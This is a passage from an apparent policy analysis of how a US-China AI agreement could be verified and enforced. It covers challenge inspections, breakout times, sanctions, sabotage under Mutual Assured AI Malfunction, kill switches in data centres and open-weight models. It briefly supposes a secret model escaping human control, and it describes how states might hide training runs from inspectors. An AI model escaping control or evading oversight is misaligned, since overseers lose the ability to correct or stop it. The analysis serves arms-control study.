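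No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has accused several members of breaking the convention, and investigators have examined chemical attacks in Syria, but with the Syrian government's consent and under a separate arrangement. A government that demands a challenge inspection has to make a formal accusation, may expose an informant, and looks foolish if the site is empty. American officials had that last problem in North Korea, where they suspected that tunnels at Kumchang-ri held a secret nuclear plant, negotiated for months to get in, and found the tunnels empty in May 1999.

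The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody could observe that effect. There has been no real case in almost thirty years, so nobody knows whether a powerful country would let inspectors in.

Nuclear inspectors have had more success with visits that carry no accusation. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in February 1993, the government refused and announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors follow up suspicions much more often in countries that accept the agency's stricter rules, and Baker links this to visits there being much easier to justify politically.

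An AI agreement could therefore give each government a yearly quota of visits that need no vote and no stated reason. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year on each country's territory. Negotiators could turn these into such a quota by dropping the vote and changing the rule that both the accuser and the accused approve the inspectors. The two governments could instead agree on a list of inspectors in advance, so that Beijing could not delay a visit by a week by rejecting candidates.

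During the 24 hours before access, the draft lets foreign officials watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. This helps only if the officials are already nearby. A team flying in from Beijing might arrive after trucks have left with the equipment, and find a room with powerful cooling but no servers. That would be suspicious but wouldn't prove that a training run had taken place.

### A month to detect and respond

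The whole procedure has to finish within the breakout time, which is about 30 days for 1,000 H100s and the example cap. The steps in the table take 16 days, which leaves 14 to notice the site. In this case, the chips could have reached the cap in July, two months before the informant spoke. With 10,000 hidden H100s, the run would take three days, which is less time than Beijing has to give its first explanation.

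Real disputes have taken far longer than 16 days. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military site, because it suspected that work related to nuclear weapons had been done there. It received samples from the building in September 2015, after satellite images had shown extensive demolition and earthmoving at the site. Even a cooperative government needs time to consult its armed forces, find a building's owner and agree on what visitors may see.

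Stopping the run during the dispute is one way to gain time. After a query, the host could cut power to the building until inspectors arrive, and officials at the gate could check for generators. If the building really is a furniture warehouse, this would cause little disruption. But neither government would accept a power cut at a military headquarters, and each would want to limit how often the other could request one.

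Setting the cap well below the level at which models become dangerous also gives inspectors more time to respond to a breach. If danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, a secret site with 1,000 H100s needs more than eight years to get there, so inspectors who discover the breach two months late still have plenty of time. But nobody knows where danger begins, and better algorithms keep lowering that threshold. A wide margin also prohibits a lot of harmless work.

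A government could also break the rules openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. At the rate assumed earlier, Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days and Horinger in about five weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying existing chips and closing the supply chain might extend the time to breakout to a decade or more, because a violator would first have to rebuild the industry. They reject this option because of what the world would lose, and rely instead on monitoring and the threat of a response.

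### Responses and how they could fail

In the payoff example, a violator who is caught gets a payoff of 1, the same as in an open race, and the chance of detection must exceed one third to deter cheating. If a penalty reduced that payoff to −2, a chance of one in six (about 17%) would be enough, provided the violator was certain the penalty would be imposed. If Beijing thought Washington would impose it only half the time, the required chance would rise to about 22%.

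The table compares four penalties. The entries are judgements.

| Response | Time to take effect | How it could fail | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cutting off chips** | Months or years | The violator keeps the chips it has | The other side withholds minerals |
| **Resuming development** | Days or weeks | It does not remove a dangerous model | Both sides race again |
| **Sanctions** | Weeks or months | Other countries keep trading | A wider trade war |
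| **Sabotage** | Hours, if prepared | The violator repairs the damage or moves | Retaliation, possibly war |

Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so it has little left to withhold as a penalty unless the agreement first allows some sales. Resuming development is the most credible threat, because a government that thinks its rival is racing will want to race anyway. This threat would deter Beijing more than Washington, since the United States has more chips and would probably win the renewed race. It would be useless against a secret model that had escaped human control.

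China and the United States can each veto United Nations sanctions in the Security Council. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem with a "snapback" clause, under which any one participant could restore the old sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, about six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits. The sanctions returned 30 days later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even this procedure, which was designed to be quick and veto-proof, would take up the whole breakout time in the example.

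Sabotage is a faster response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking dominance through AI. A state that tried could expect its rivals to covertly disrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make this deterrence more stable, they want governments to clarify the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities.

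This kind of deterrence needs no treaty, but it needs good intelligence, because a government can't sabotage a site it hasn't found. The two governments would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on which projects justify an attack. Otherwise each might attack something the other considered normal research. Large training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a nervous government could mistake such a failure for sabotage.

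Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme show other limits. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

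To limit this danger, the draft treaty would require an attacker to publish its target and the conditions under which it would stop. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, and other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems likely to keep that promise after a missile hits one of its data centres.

On paper, the draft makes it difficult to leave the agreement. A government would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and give up or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. Nobody could force the United States or China to comply. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that they leave out of their draft, a switch built into the data centres that would let each government permanently shut down the other's chips. It would work within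 seconds, but it is the kind of function Beijing feared in Nvidia's H20 chip.

### Countries whose consent matters early

If only the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues expect the next-closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Most other countries could therefore join later, but a few matter from the start because they make the chips or host data centres.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter because they have records that a chip registry needs. Japan matters too, because its companies supply machines and light-sensitive chemicals that advanced chip factories cannot easily replace. Even close allies take time to persuade. The United States tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, but Japan's related rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September 2023.

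These governments would also want a say. Under the draft treaty, they could recommend amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. South Korea would have to admit inspectors to its memory factories and accept lower sales if the rules reduced demand, without a vote on the inspections or the rules.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because Beijing would not accept it as a party to an agreement. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's factories, but it would be more sensitive because Taiwan is central to the chip industry in a way it never was to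 the nuclear industry.

Governments that host foreign-owned data centres have to let inspectors in as well. In December 1987 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty banning their medium-range missiles, some of which were on American bases in Western Europe. Three days later, the United States and the five host countries signed an agreement allowing Soviet inspectors onto the bases. Malaysia could similarly admit American and Chinese inspectors to data centres where Chinese companies rent chips.

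Barnett thinks economic or diplomatic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of uncooperative states. But tracking could still become infeasible if those states held enough untracked chips. Researchers could also move there to continue work that the agreement bans elsewhere.

### Models that anyone can download

Countries that could not carry out large training runs themselves can still get the results through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A site with 100 H100 chips would need more than two years to match the training of DeepSeek-V3, but its owner can download the finished model in a few hours and use the chips to improve it. The draft treaty limits this further training, but only in member countries.

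As long as published models are not too dangerous, an agreement can concentrate on the few countries able to train better ones. If a dangerous open-weight model were released, it would run on a handful of chips, so inspectors would need access almost everywhere, and even one country's refusal could matter. The US and China therefore have a reason to agree first on which models nobody should publish, and then try to bring in the rest of the world. They would also need to persuade developers elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France, not to release models that American and Chinese companies had to keep private.

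### Existing multilateral efforts

Three efforts to involve more countries made progress in 2026. None of them yet lets one country check what another is doing.

| Effort | Who takes part | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| **UN framework** | Proposed for all UN members | Independent oversight requested, but not yet designed |
| **Paris Call** | Nine governments and several AI companies | Outside evaluation of companies' models, "where appropriate" |
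| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | At least 34 countries, including China | None in official descriptions |

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported from a summit in Barbados. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This is the only one of the three efforts that would include both Washington and Beijing, but Guterres's term ends on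 December 31, so his successor will have to persuade both governments to take part.

The Paris Call of November 9 is more specific. In the text, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides commit to sharing information about serious incidents. The text calls for quick results on verification but provides for no inspections. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth. Japan and the Netherlands signed, which could make the call a useful place to discuss supply records, but South Korea, the United States and China did not.

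Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on July 16, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Five more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organization's stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Its founders include Indonesia, one of the countries for which the United States now requires chip export licences because of the risk of diversion. China could use the organization to persuade such countries to admit inspectors, while the United States would be better placed to approach Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.
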